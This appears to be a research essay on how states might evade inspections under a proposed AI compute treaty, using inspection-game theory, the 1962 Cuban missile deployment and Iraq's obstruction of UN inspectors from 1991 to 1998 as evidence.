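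Avenhaus and Krieger (2011), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, calculated a similar effect for a nuclear plant that receives two surprise inspections a year. If each inspection misses half of all violations, the penalty for detection must be at least 50 percent of what the operator would gain from a full year of undetected cheating. According to their formula, the figure rises to about 63 percent if the operator's average loss from false alarms is a tenth of that gain per inspection. They expect the real loss to be much smaller and conclude that planners can ignore false alarms. That is reasonable for occasional measurement errors at a declared plant, but much less so if someone causes the alarms on purpose.

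Avenhaus also considers an inspector who can set the false-alarm rate, by demanding more or less evidence, and credibly announce it. In this model, the inspector's best choice is the lowest rate that still makes the state comply. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger 1991) reaches the same answer for a partner that would like to cheat but can be deterred. The accuser's payoff rises as it demands more evidence, until the partner starts cheating and the payoff drops sharply. Demanding slightly too much evidence therefore hurts the accuser far more than demanding slightly too little, which is an argument for accepting a few extra false alarms.

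Weissenberger's answer changes if the partner might comply without monitoring. If the only uncertainty is whether the partner needs deterring or would always comply, verification is worthwhile only when the chance that the partner needs deterring exceeds the false-alarm rate multiplied by the share of the treaty's value that a false accusation destroys. For example, if a false accusation destroys half of that value and the inspector must accept a 30 percent false-alarm rate to deter cheating, the threshold is 15 percent. A state that doubled the false-alarm rate with decoys would double the threshold to 30 percent. Some of its partners might then decide that inspections were doing more harm than good.

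The inspector could also respond differently to weak and strong evidence. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky find that a government able to commit to a policy in advance may do best to retaliate less after especially ambiguous signals. They also find that pursuing too much certainty can weaken deterrence. A government that gets conclusive proof in some cases may stop responding in all the others, and a cheat would then only have to avoid leaving conclusive proof.

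O'Neill suggests adding a second check before any accusation, such as drilling for radioactivity wherever seismographs indicate a nuclear test. O'Neill calls this a "sluggish" system, which misses some violations but rarely accuses an innocent state. In one example, a more sluggish system cuts the rate of false accusations from 24 to 10 percent while barely changing the share of violations that lead to an accusation. Cheating rises from 12.5 to 14.3 percent because the state knows that its rival has become more cautious, but both governments still prefer the new system. For a suspected data center, a screening visit could serve as the second check.

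A false alarm does the most damage if it uses up the last inspection. *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) models an inspector who can make one inspection at any time during a fixed period, which ends with a check that reveals any violation. The violator doesn't notice the inspection unless it raises an alarm. After a false alarm, the violator starts cheating immediately, as in Dresher's game once the inspector has used up the quota. If the inspection never misses a violation or raises a false alarm, a violation goes undetected for 37 percent of the period on average. If half of the inspections that come before the violation raise a false alarm, the average rises to 42 percent. The increase is modest because these alarms occur by chance, and a violator who could trigger one at will would do better.

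### Looking armed without being armed

A state may also want its rivals to suspect it, because suspicion can frighten them. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) analyzes a small country that may have acquired weapons of mass destruction and a big power deciding whether to attack it. One of the paper's motivating cases is Iraq, which in the late 1990s kept its enemies unsure whether it had such weapons when it no longer did.

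The small country first decides whether to pay for a weapons program, which may fail. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who cost little and never make mistakes. The big power's leader may be a dove who never attacks, a hawk who always attacks, or an opportunist who attacks an unarmed country but not one with proven weapons. The small country might also be willing to share its weapons with terrorists, so proven weapons can alarm the big power as well as deter it.

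In Baliga and Sjöström's model, if inspections always reveal the truth, the small country always tries to arm, because an opportunistic big-power leader would attack it if it had no weapons. Without inspections, doubt about whether it is armed gives it some protection, so it may not build the weapons. For weapons programs in a middle range of cost, every type of big-power leader does better without inspections, because the small country is less likely to arm. If the program is cheap, at least some opportunists would rather know the truth, even though demanding inspections makes the small country more likely to arm.

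Doubt about whether the small country is armed can help or hurt it. Some opportunists hold back when the country is unarmed, but others attack when it is armed, although proof of its weapons would have deterred them. Suppose the weapons program has an even chance of success, and an attack does 10 units of harm to the country if it is unarmed and 6 if it is armed. Without the cost of inspections, Baliga and Sjöström's formula then implies that ambiguity is worse for the country than openness if the leaders who attack despite the doubt outnumber those it deters by more than five to three.

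Decoys and staged signals could create this kind of doubt for less than the cost of a real program. A country behind in AI might build an impressive but empty facility to suggest a secret project that could soon catch up. It would have to keep inspectors out, because a single visit would expose the bluff. That conflicts with using decoys to exhaust inspectors, which requires letting them in so that they waste a visit. Secret AI is also a less certain deterrent than a nuclear weapon, because rivals may be unsure what a hidden model could do in a war, and may worry more about letting the project finish than about attacking it.

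### When staged suspicion hurts the state behind it

Staging false alarms is most dangerous if other governments act on suspicion alone. If a secret project left alone would do a rival ten times as much harm as carrying out an attack on it would, attacking is worthwhile once the rival thinks the chance that the project exists is above 10 percent. Decoys offer some protection against a strike on a single building, because the rival doesn't know which one is real, but not against sanctions, which fall on the whole country. Decoys may also make the rival more confident that a project exists somewhere.

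The danger grows if someone proves that an alarm was staged. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a state has a secret project, and believes that states with such projects stage false alarms half the time and other states only 2 percent of the time. Proof of staging would raise the rival's estimate to about 74 percent. Finding an empty warehouse would raise it much less, because companies build and abandon warehouses for ordinary reasons. A state planning decoys would therefore want each one to have a believable innocent purpose, which also limits how suspicious it can look.

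A state cannot easily choose who sees its signals, so a display that deters one adversary could provoke another. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* considers a nation with one adversary that would attack if the nation looked weak and another that would strike first if the nation seemed to be growing strong. Ambiguity about its strength can still be the nation's best choice, depending on how hawkish the adversaries are and how accurate their intelligence is.

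A state's reputation for suspicious behavior can also help other states hide their own actions. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky find that attackers are more likely to imitate a state already known for aggression. They cite the cyberattack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics, which American authorities say Russian military intelligence routed through North Korean internet addresses. A state that regularly staged suspicious AI activity might be blamed for another state's suspicious activity.

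Rivals could also respond by racing. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two countries that would almost certainly both prefer that neither acquire new weapons, although each would want them if it expected the other to arm. There is a small chance that either country would arm no matter what, and under some conditions this is enough to make an arms race certain. If the chance is low enough, the countries can almost always avoid a race by talking to each other beforehand. A staged AI project would make its owner look more likely to arm whatever happens, and the talks depend on that suspicion staying low. If the rival then built a real project in response to the fake one, the state that staged it would have paid for decoys and ended up further behind.

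Finally, decoys can bring more inspectors to the real site. Suppose a country has ten suspicious sites, one of which is real, and attracts two inspections a year. The yearly chance of discovery is 20 percent. If it builds ten decoys and alarmed governments respond by requesting ten inspections, inspectors visit half of the 20 sites and the chance rises to 50 percent. Adding decoys lowers the risk only if the number of inspections grows by a smaller proportion than the number of sites. The draft treaty allows 20 inspections a year, so a country that already attracts all 20 can build decoys without drawing more, but a country that has attracted little attention could greatly increase its chance of being discovered.

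These dangers would be smaller for the United States and China than for most countries. Baliga and Sjöström (2008) argue that a nuclear-armed state is unlikely to be attacked without strong evidence that it is about to share its weapons with terrorists. If the two countries were already developing AI as fast as they could, a few more suspicious buildings would hardly speed up the race. But if a treaty had slowed them both down, each could speed up in response to an alarm.

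A state also has an advantage if its training run would finish before its rivals could agree on sanctions, raise the inspection quota or build projects of their own. It could decide that the finished model was worth a ruined reputation. A state that wanted to run a secret project for years, or to stay in the treaty afterward, would have much more to lose.

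## Soviet maskirovka and the 1962 missile deployment in Cuba

Historical cases can show that a deception was feasible and how it came to light, but not how often deceptions succeed, because undiscovered ones are missing from the record. The Soviet missile deployment in Cuba in 1962 is unusually well documented, since American officials counted and graded their intelligence reports afterwards and the government later released the results. The case is also directly relevant to false alarms, because Washington had received more than 200 false reports of missiles in Cuba before the Soviet Union sent any.

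### What maskirovka covers

Maskirovka, or military deception, ranges from nets over a tank to a false account of a whole campaign. Hansen (2002), in *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis*, writes that its main aim is to hide Russian intentions by misleading an adversary about an operation's nature, size and timing. Hansen, who worked for the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, adds that Russian military texts treat maskirovka as a skill for specialists to study and refine.

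Soviet military writers commonly divided maskirovka into four activities. Concealment hides real forces, and imitation uses dummies to suggest forces that aren't there. Demonstrative maneuvers are real movements that draw attention to the wrong place or purpose. Disinformation spreads false stories through diplomats, agents or the press. A decoy data center would be imitation. A staged signal could be a demonstrative maneuver, such as a convoy, or disinformation, such as a planted report.

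### Counting bombers over Moscow

Deception can make a force look larger as well as smaller. The Soviet May Day parade in 1954 included one new four-engine jet bomber, which NATO called the Bison. During rehearsals in April 1955, Western observers saw as many as ten flying together. According to *May Day* (1955), a briefing for the US National Security Council, American analysts had until then expected only 50 Bisons to be in service by mid-1957. The US Air Force now inferred from the ten in the air that at least 17 existed, and calculated that Soviet factories would build 247 by the end of 1957.

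A more famous display followed on Aviation Day that July. CIA's *Soviet Aviation Show Off Plans* (1955) records that Soviet engineers at a trade fair in Toronto had told people to watch for "something new" at the show. Accounts of the flypast disagree. In Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012), the same ten bombers passed the reviewing stand six times and observers counted 60. In MiGFlug's *The M-4 Bison* (2026), a popular history, ten Bisons passed, flew out of sight and returned with eight more, so observers counted 28. MiGFlug also cites a CIA projection of 800 Bisons by 1960, compared with about 93 ever built.

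Historians still dispute whether Soviet leaders planned the double counting or Western observers misled themselves. The April briefing shows that the Air Force had raised its projections steeply before the July flypast, so the flypast alone cannot have created the "bomber gap".

In 1956 a Senate inquiry concluded that the Soviet Union already had more long-range bombers than the United States, and Congress gave the American bomber force an extra several hundred million dollars. Flights by the new high-altitude U-2 spy plane soon proved the inquiry wrong. U-2s flew over the Soviet Union five times between June 20 and July 10, 1956. The Air Force had claimed that the Soviets had almost 100 Bison bombers, but according to the CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*, photographs of nine bomber bases showed none. If Soviet leaders did plan the flypast, it made their bomber force look stronger than it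 was for about a year, but the United States responded by building more bombers.

### Operation Anadyr

In Cuba, Soviet planners wanted the United States to see fewer weapons than were there. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, decided in the spring of 1962 to station nuclear missiles on the island, 145 kilometers from the American coast. Hansen reconstructs the operation from Soviet, Cuban and American accounts. Five officers formed the core of the planning staff and avoided using typists. From May to October, couriers carried every message about the deployment by hand, which left no radio traffic to intercept.

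The planners named the operation Anadyr, after a river in the far northeast of the Soviet Union, and issued many units skis, felt boots and fleece-lined parkas. They told missile engineers that the mission was to take intercontinental missiles to an Arctic island. When a general in Cuba later asked why the troops had brought winter clothing, a planner replied that tropical clothing could have given the secret away.

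Troops traveled by night in guarded trains to eight ports. Crews hid weapons in the holds, boarded up equipment on deck to look like part of the ship, and shielded crates with metal sheets to defeat infrared cameras. They parked tractors and harvesters on the top deck, in plain view. Each captain received a sealed envelope with a smaller one inside, to open at set coordinates in the Atlantic in the presence of a KGB officer. The captain learned only then that the ship was bound for Cuba. The voyage usually took 18 to 20 days. The soldiers spent it below deck, where the temperature reached 49°C or more, and came up in small groups for a few minutes at night.

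At Mariel, one of three ports that received missiles, the Soviets built a cinder-block wall around the unloading area, and residents within a mile of the waterfront had to leave their homes. Hansen says the first missiles arrived there on September 8, although a CIA summary, *The Cuban Missile*, gives September 15. Convoys took the missiles inland at night, with Soviet escorts who wore Cuban uniforms and gave orders in Spanish. By late October about 41,900 Soviet personnel were in Cuba, four times as many as American agencies thought.

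Soviet officials meanwhile denied the deployment. On September 4, Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin assured Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, that Moscow would place no surface-to-surface missiles in Cuba. Dobrynin probably believed this, since the Soviet government had lied to him, according to War on the Rocks' *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba*. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko gave President Kennedy a similar assurance on October 18, two days after the president learned of the missiles.

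The Soviet planners relied on concealment and disinformation, and Hansen's account mentions no dummy missile sites. The case therefore offers little evidence about decoy buildings but much more about how analysts handle unreliable reports. However, Soviet units built the launch sites in the open, without fences, and did not try to hide the missiles from the air until after Kennedy had announced their discovery.

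### The September estimate and the gap in the flights

U-2 photographs from August 29 showed sites in western Cuba for anti-aircraft missiles, which could not reach the United States. On September 10 senior officials met at the White House to decide where the U-2s should fly next. Lehman (1962), in *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, an internal review from a month after the crisis broke, explains why they were cautious. A U-2 had flown over Soviet territory on August 30 and caused a diplomatic protest, another had been lost over China two days before the meeting, and the new missiles in Cuba might shoot down another.

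The officials replaced two long flights with four short ones that avoided known anti-aircraft sites. Bad weather then stretched the program to 26 days. As a result, no U-2 photographed western Cuba between August 29 and October 14, a gap of 46 days. Lehman calculates that a flight could not have spotted missile equipment near the town of San Cristóbal before September 17, so the gap delayed discovery there by at most about four weeks.

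During the gap, on September 19, the American intelligence agencies issued a formal estimate, CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962). The analysts judged that a Soviet nuclear force in Cuba would be "incompatible with Soviet policy as we presently estimate it," though they advised examining the possibility carefully. According to Lehman, Washington had not yet received an eyewitness report of the new missiles. The analysts had relied mainly on past Soviet behavior, and Moscow had never stationed such weapons abroad.

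John McCone, the director of the CIA, disagreed with them. On September 10 he had cabled from the French Riviera that the Soviets might be installing expensive air defenses to keep spy planes away while they brought in offensive missiles. Lehman later found that two groups of anti-aircraft sites had surrounded the areas planned for those missiles. McCone had come close to the truth by asking what the defenses were for, even though he had no reliable sightings of offensive missiles.

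On October 14, Major Richard Heyser flew a U-2 over San Cristóbal and took 928 photographs in six minutes. Photo interpreters identified a missile site the next day, and officials told Kennedy about it on October 16.

### Two years of false reports

Refugees, agents and travelers had been describing Soviet weapons in Cuba since Fidel Castro took power in 1959. Several hundred reports of everything from small arms to intercontinental missiles date from before August 1960, when the Soviet Union had not yet supplied Cuba with any weapons. Some later sources described weapons in caves and underground hangars, or Chinese troops on the island. Lehman mentions that the subject had "a history reaching back to our Man in Havana," Graham Greene's 1958 novel about a vacuum-cleaner salesman who invents secret military installations in Cuba and sells the drawings to British intelligence.

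American officials checked these reports in several batches. The first three rows of the table come from Lehman's review, and the last comes from McCone's February 1963 letter to Kennedy, which appears in the CIA's *The Aftermath*, a collection of post-crisis documents.

| Reports | Number | Correct about offensive missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Missile reports in CIA files from before January 1962 | 211 | 0 |
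| Reports in the photo interpreters' published checks, May 31 to October 5, 1962 | 138 | 0 confirmed |
| Reports of possible offensive weapons sent for formal photo checks, mid-August to mid-October 1962 | 25 | 0 confirmed |
| Agent and refugee reports that McCone's staff analyzed after the crisis | about 3,500 | 8 |

Eight reports in 3,500 is a base rate of about 1 in 440. Even a test that kept all eight and threw out 99 percent of the rest would have left about 35 misleading reports, so a report that passed would have had less than a one in five chance of being right. Munson and Southard, CIA officers who each led a year-long reconstruction of the Soviet operation, reached a similar conclusion in *Two Witnesses for the Defense*. One of the reconstructions covered more than 14,000 reports, and they found that even in hindsight nobody could piece together a coherent account of the deployment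 from those reports alone.

By the summer of 1962, many of the reports were honest sightings of anti-aircraft missiles rather than offensive ones. In late August, for example, refugees' accounts led analysts to mark four farms near Sagua la Grande as suspected missile sites. Photographs then showed an anti-aircraft battery in the area. Lehman notes that analysts who knew about the battery could have dismissed a later report of offensive missiles there as another sighting of it, although no such report came in. Genuine but permitted activity can therefore hide a violation better than an invented story. Ordinary data centers could hide violations from AI inspectors in the same way.

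### How much the false reports delayed discovery

Because of the long run of errors, a senior CIA official told the staff who wrote the agency's daily reports in mid-August 1962 not to publish anything about missile bases in Cuba until photo interpreters had checked it. This resembles the second check that O'Neill recommends before an accusation, and it made sense while planes were photographing the whole island. When flights over western Cuba stopped, reports from there could no longer be checked. Most of the analysts weren't cleared to know about the flight plans, so they didn't realize that the photographs they were waiting for would be delayed.

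A second restriction followed because officials feared that leaks about offensive weapons would limit the president's options in a crisis. Lehman estimates that without this restriction, Kennedy might have heard about suspicious activity near San Cristóbal just over a week earlier.

Analysts did recognize the first good reports. On September 12, an observer in Havana saw a convoy carrying long, canvas-covered objects and, under questioning, identified them as resembling SS-4s, the type of missile the Soviets had sent. A second observer saw a convoy heading toward San Cristóbal on September 17. CIA analysts received the second report on September 27, soon matched it with the first, and by October 3 had asked for photographs of the area. *HUMINT Reports Raised Suspicions about Soviet Missiles in Cuba* (Keeley, 2022) counts eight or ten significant reports from human sources in the second half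 of September, which fits McCone's figure of eight.

The flight on October 14 came 27 days after September 17, when the site might first have been visible from the air. The second observer's report took ten of those days to reach Washington. Analysts needed up to six more to compare it with other evidence and prepare their request. The committee that approved flights met six days later, and another five passed before the plane flew, mostly because of weather. Most of the delay came from slow communications, bureaucracy and clouds, and little of it from disbelief.

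Lehman and McCone were reviewing their own agency and had reason to judge it generously. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an outside panel under James Killian, called the deployment a "near-total intelligence surprise" and listed 35 warning signs that the agencies had failed to put together. Hansen believes that analysts trained to recognize deception could have uncovered the missiles long before the October flight. Lehman's dates suggest that they could have gained at most four weeks at San Cristóbal, because there was nothing recognizable to photograph there before September 17.

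It is also hard to tell how much of the analysts' skepticism came from the false reports and how much from their mistaken certainty that the Soviets would not risk a confrontation. McCone told Kennedy that this certainty had led analysts to dismiss contrary evidence, and mentioned the two years of false reports as a further difficulty. Either alone might have been enough to make them skeptical. Training may not remove the problem. *The Perils of Analysis* (Smith, 2007) reviews a defense of the September estimate by Sherman Kent, whose office drafted it, and concludes that analysts can know about common errors of reasoning and still make them.

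### Whether anyone planted the reports

Neither Lehman nor Munson and Southard trace the false reports to Soviet or Cuban agents. The 211 reports from before 1962 cannot have been preparation for Anadyr, since Khrushchev had not yet thought of the operation. They were probably a mixture of rumors, honest mistakes and fabrications by people who wanted the United States to act against Castro.

Hansen does describe a planted campaign in 1962, but the information was accurate. The planners reportedly leaked true details of the deployment to Cuban exile groups and their newspapers in Miami, which the CIA distrusted. Between June and September, Cuban intelligence also intercepted about 17,000 letters to the United States that mentioned Soviet troops or missiles, then let them through in late September. The aim was to make analysts dismiss true reports because they came from people who had so often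 been wrong.

The evidence for this campaign is thin. Hansen relies on one former Cuban intelligence officer, Domingo Amuchastegui, and cautions that no other Cuban officer had published an account. *Soviet Deception* (Clark, 2021) tells the same story but cites Hansen. Amuchastegui considered the campaign highly effective, but the letters went out around the time CIA analysts were already narrowing their search to San Cristóbal. At best, the campaign may have helped keep other true reports from standing out.

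If the story is right, the Soviets and Cubans exploited false alarms that other people had raised. This takes less work than staging them, and an AI treaty could be vulnerable to the same tactic. If a state's dissidents had already made several wild claims about secret data centers, the state could leak the location of a real one through the least credible dissident. Inspectors might then mistake a later tip from a serious source for a repeat of an old rumor.

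### How an inspection treaty would differ

Nobody has shown that a government caused the false alarms in the Cuban case, which weakens it as evidence for induced false alarms. The case does show that a record of wrong reports can make analysts doubt later reports of the same kind. Munson and Southard compare the problem to the boy who cried wolf, and say that intelligence collectors cannot expect analysts to accept a good report at once if similar sources have usually been wrong.

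Yet the false reports also drew attention to Cuba. Munson and Southard note that these reports had long been one reason for flying over the island, and the better reports of September led directly to the flight that found the missiles. A Soviet planner who staged missile scares in early 1962 would have risked more flights just before the real missiles arrived. If a treaty capped inspections, a state that had already reached the cap would not face that risk.

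In 1962, the United States usually allowed only two U-2 flights over Cuba a month, so reports competed for flights much as tips under a treaty would compete for inspections. But one flight could check many reported sites, so false leads used up little flight capacity, whereas an inspection team visits one building at a time. The planes stayed away from western Cuba because American officials feared losing one. Inspectors with a legal right of entry would not face that danger, and a refusal to admit them would itself be informative, although either superpower could still veto the visit under the draft AI treaty.

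Photographs were also enough to confirm that the missiles were in Cuba, but they might not be enough to identify an AI data center. An SS-4 site had concrete slabs, fuel trucks and hundreds of meters of thick cable, and trained interpreters recognized it within a day. Inspectors would probably have to go inside a data center to tell that it was used for AI. The Soviets kept their missiles secret for about five weeks, and by late October only about half of the 36 SS-4s were ready for fueling. Time would matter more with AI, because a large hidden cluster could pass the draft treaty's training limit much sooner.

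After the Soviets agreed to withdraw their missiles, sources in Cuba continued to report that some remained hidden. CIA analysts could not disprove every report, so in a memorandum of November 29, 1962, they used ship voyages to estimate how many missiles had arrived. Only seven of the Soviet freighters in the Cuban arms buildup had hatches large enough for the missiles. These ships had made 13 voyages, six of which had almost certainly carried missiles, probably six or seven at a time. That implied a total of at least 36, consistent with the 42 that Moscow said it had delivered and removed. The analysts concluded, without searching every reported site, that few, if any, missiles remained. Inspectors with good records of chip production and sales could similarly estimate the maximum size of a hidden data center, though the estimate would be only as reliable as their count of smuggled chips.

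## How Iraq wore down UN inspections, 1991–1998

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave UN weapons inspectors the right to visit any site in Iraq without notice, as often as they wanted. Iraq obstructed them for more than seven years anyway, and when they left in December 1998 they still could not confirm that it had disarmed. If a state can exhaust inspectors with unlimited visits, a generous inspection quota will not be enough to protect an AI treaty.

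### UNSCOM's powers and resources

Inspectors from the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) dealt with Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled nuclear weapons. Security Council Resolution 687, adopted in April 1991, required Iraq to declare all these weapons so that inspectors could check the declarations and supervise the weapons' destruction. The Arms Control Association notes that the burden of proof was on Iraq and the Council made the lifting of sanctions depend on the result. Rolf Ekéus, a Swedish diplomat, led UNSCOM until 1997, when Richard Butler, an Australian, took over.

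Butler described UNSCOM's resources in two closing reports, which circulated with the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999). Just over 200 long-term staff worked in Baghdad, Bahrain and New York, and about 700 visiting experts a year joined short missions, mostly to inspect the more than 300 sites under regular monitoring. The budget was around $35 million a year, excluding the salaries of staff on loan from governments and the spy-plane flights that governments provided for free. Most of the experts in Baghdad stayed for three to six months, which Butler thought too short to learn how Iraq's programs worked.

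### Declarations that kept changing

Iraq's first declaration, which UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* dates to April 18, 1991, covered some chemical weapons and missiles. UNSCOM later concluded that a committee of senior officials had decided to surrender mainly the least modern weapons and keep the rest, along with the means to make more. In June, IAEA inspectors photographed nuclear equipment that Iraq had kept back. Iraq then secretly destroyed many of its undeclared weapons and said it had kept no records of the destruction.

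Because of the missing records, UNSCOM could never reconcile what Iraq had made or imported with what it had used, surrendered or destroyed. It had hoped to estimate Iraq's remaining weapons this way, much as CIA analysts had estimated how many missiles reached Cuba by counting ships. Inspectors dug up the places where Iraq claimed to have blown up its missile warheads, but found no remains of about 50 of them. Iraq also had no inventory for more than 500 tonnes of missile fuel it claimed to have destroyed. A state under an AI treaty could create the same problem by claiming to have scrapped several thousand chips without keeping the serial numbers. Inspectors might then spend years looking for chips that no longer existed.

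Iraq revised its declarations many times, usually after inspectors had found evidence against the previous version. Butler's reports include these examples:

| Subject | Earlier account | Later account | What came before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared weapons | None existed | Iraq had secretly destroyed them in 1991 (admitted March 1992) | UNSCOM told Iraq it had evidence of retained weapons |
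| Biological weapons | No offensive program | Iraq had made agents but no weapons (July 1995) | UNSCOM reported that Iraq's account was incomplete |
| Biological weapons | Agents but no weapons | Iraq had deployed weapons for combat (August 1995) | A senior official defected |
| Missile launchers | Destroyed in July 1991 | Destroyed in October 1991 (admitted August 1997) | Aerial images contradicted the July date |

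UN inspectors nearly missed Iraq's biological program. Charles Duelfer, an American who was UNSCOM's deputy chairman from 1993, describes the episode in an oral history, *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (Duelfer and Sutterlin, 2000). UNSCOM had no full-time biologist until 1994. Its staff then noticed that Iraq had imported tonnes of growth medium, a bacterial nutrient hospitals buy by the kilogram. Iraqi officials blamed poorly educated clerks who had kept rounding up the order.

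In the spring of 1995 Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, offered Ekéus a deal. If UNSCOM's June report was positive about missiles and chemical weapons, Iraq would answer its questions about biological weapons. Ekéus agreed, over the objections of Duelfer and others. Iraq made a partial admission on July 1. Five weeks later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programs, fled to Jordan. Iraqi officials didn't know what Kamel would reveal, so they admitted much more and handed over 150 crates of documents. According to the Iraq Inquiry, a British investigation, they also conceded that their earlier disclosures had been "deliberately misleading." UNSCOM had to withdraw favorable conclusions it had already given the Security Council.

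### Moving material while inspectors waited

In 1991, inspectors often told Iraq a day in advance which site they would visit. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that investigated Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, found that officials used the day to remove material and brought it back after the inspectors left. The draft AI treaty allows the same delay, but the site is kept under watch during that time.

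Even when inspectors came without notice, guards could gain time by holding them at the gate. According to an American intelligence briefing reported by DVIDS, a US military news service, guards at a site at Fallujah stopped inspectors for several hours in 1991 while equipment left by the back. An inspector writing in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, recalls a similar scene at a military site, where the inspectors saw the trucks leaving and gave chase, but the Iraqis shot at them. At a 1996 press briefing reported by the United Nations (1996), Ekéus said Iraq had stored weapons material on trucks, which drove around the country when inspectors approached and later returned to where they had started. Iraq also kept 197 pieces of glassware for making chemical weapons, which it moved around Baghdad in shipping containers until 1996.

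Iraq's security services worked hard to learn where inspectors were going. The Iraq Survey Group, drawing on interviews with former officials, reported that the services bugged hotel rooms, intercepted phone calls and tried to recruit inspectors with promises of future business. Iraqi officers traveling with the teams warned sites by walkie-talkie, in a prearranged code, when they learned the destination. Teams regularly arrived to find files missing and computers wiped.

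Emptying a real site wastes a visit much as a decoy does, and it costs far less than constructing a building. The emptied site also stays under suspicion, since the material may return. A large AI cluster would be harder to clear out in an hour, because the substation and cooling equipment would remain even if trucks took the chips away. Data and records would be much easier to remove.

### The 1996 procedures for sensitive sites

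After Kamel's defection, UNSCOM began to investigate how Iraq hid things as well as what it hid. The investigation led to the Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization, which also protected Saddam Hussein. In March 1996 Iraq refused to let inspectors into several of these organizations' sites. In June it kept them out of about three more, and Iraqi crews pointed anti-aircraft weapons at UNSCOM's helicopters. On June 12 the Security Council demanded immediate access to all sites. According to UNSCOM's chronology, Iraq turned away another team the next day.

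Meanwhile, the United States was seeking support for a military strike if Iraq kept refusing. The Council gave Iraq one more chance and sent Ekéus to Baghdad, where on June 22 Aziz signed a promise of "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access." But Ekéus had also negotiated separate procedures, or modalities, for any site that Iraq declared sensitive. Only a limited number of inspectors could enter, and they had to wait for a senior Iraqi official to arrive, which took about an hour and a half in Baghdad and longer elsewhere. They could watch the perimeter while they waited.

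Participants disagreed about this deal. The declassified US Department of Defense note *Why did UNSCOM Executive Director Ekeus agree to the sensitive site modalities?* records that Ekéus saw no other way to make Iraq comply and thought the deal strengthened UNSCOM's rights. It adds that Iraq later used the procedures to delay and limit access. Duelfer thought the procedures gave away the access promised in the joint statement and ended the last chance of the Council agreeing on the use of force. But he conceded that Ekéus had good arguments and that refusing the deal might not have changed the outcome.

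Delaying inspectors did not always protect Iraq. In July 1998 inspectors at Air Force headquarters found a document showing that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared, which left those bombs unaccounted for. Iraqi officials took the document from the chief inspector. The head of Iraq's liaison office with the inspectors later told the Iraq Survey Group that a brigadier was imprisoned for failing to hide it, though he had been given more than an hour to do so.

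### Objections to inspectors' nationality

In late October 1997 Iraq demanded that American inspectors leave and objected to UNSCOM's use of American U-2s. On November 13 it expelled the Americans, and Butler withdrew most of the other staff. According to Fox News' *Iraq Inspections Timeline*, the Americans returned on November 20, after Russia helped defuse the crisis. Russia also proposed that UNSCOM replace its single American deputy chairman with five, one from each permanent member of the Security Council, but the other commissioners did not agree.

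Iraq tried again in January 1998 by blocking a team under Scott Ritter, an American. According to Reuters' *Chronology of events in Iraq crisis* (1998), Iraq called Ritter a spy, which American officials denied. The complaint about nationality was well chosen, because the United States supplied much of UNSCOM's equipment and was the government most willing to bomb Iraq. Other Security Council members could sympathize with the complaint without defending Iraq's weapons.

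The draft AI treaty would make this kind of objection easier, since the accused state must approve the inspectors before a visit. Iraq had to provoke an international crisis to keep Americans out for a week. A party to the draft treaty could reject one inspector after another, claiming that each worked for a foreign intelligence service.

### Presidential sites and the end of cooperation

The next dispute was about Saddam Hussein's palaces and the large compounds around them. American officials warned that the palaces might contain anthrax. Duelfer considered this absurd and did not expect to find weapons there, but thought that UNSCOM could not do its job if Iraq could declare any area off limits.

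In February 1998 Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, flew to Baghdad and agreed that a special group, including diplomats, would visit these sites. The agreement prevented an attack, but it also showed that Iraq could bypass UNSCOM and negotiate with its superiors. According to Duelfer, Annan used the word "cowboys" about the inspectors in a private Council briefing, and Duelfer wrote a letter of resignation but did not send it. In April, UNSCOM (1998) reminded the Council that access was only a means of removing Iraq's weapons. By then, diplomats had negotiated for months over who could enter which buildings.

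Relations broke down that summer. American tests had found traces linked to the nerve agent VX on fragments of Iraqi warheads, although Iraq denied ever loading VX into weapons. Later tests by French and Swiss laboratories were inconclusive, according to the Iraq Survey Group. In early August Aziz demanded that Butler declare Iraq disarmed, and Butler refused. On August 5 Iraq stopped all disarmament inspections and allowed only routine monitoring of sites that inspectors already visited. It ended the monitoring on October 31, then reversed that decision two weeks later under threat of an American air strike.

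On December 15 Butler reported that Iraq's conduct had prevented any progress, and the inspectors left. American and British forces began four days of bombing the next morning. Iraq announced on December 19 that UNSCOM would never return.

Butler's report was controversial. Edwards's *Iraq and Arms Inspectors*, an article strongly critical of American policy, cites a UN diplomat quoted in the *Washington Post* as saying that Butler could have reported difficulties in only five of about 300 recent inspections. That is less than 2 percent, but the figure is hard to interpret because most of UNSCOM's monitoring inspections took place at sites that Iraq had declared, where it had little reason to refuse entry. A state that hides everything in a few buildings can cooperate with 98 percent of inspections and still reveal nothing.

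### Whether Iraq planted false leads

UNSCOM uncovered many Iraqi deceptions, nearly all of them meant to make Iraq look innocent. Iraqi officials scattered unrelated parts where they claimed to have destroyed missile warheads, so that inspectors would count the parts and close the case. Staff at al-Atheer, a center for nuclear weapons work, altered the site to disguise its purpose and rehearsed their cover stories in mock inspections. Butler's annex on Iraqi obstruction lists no empty site that Iraq had made to look like a weapons plant.

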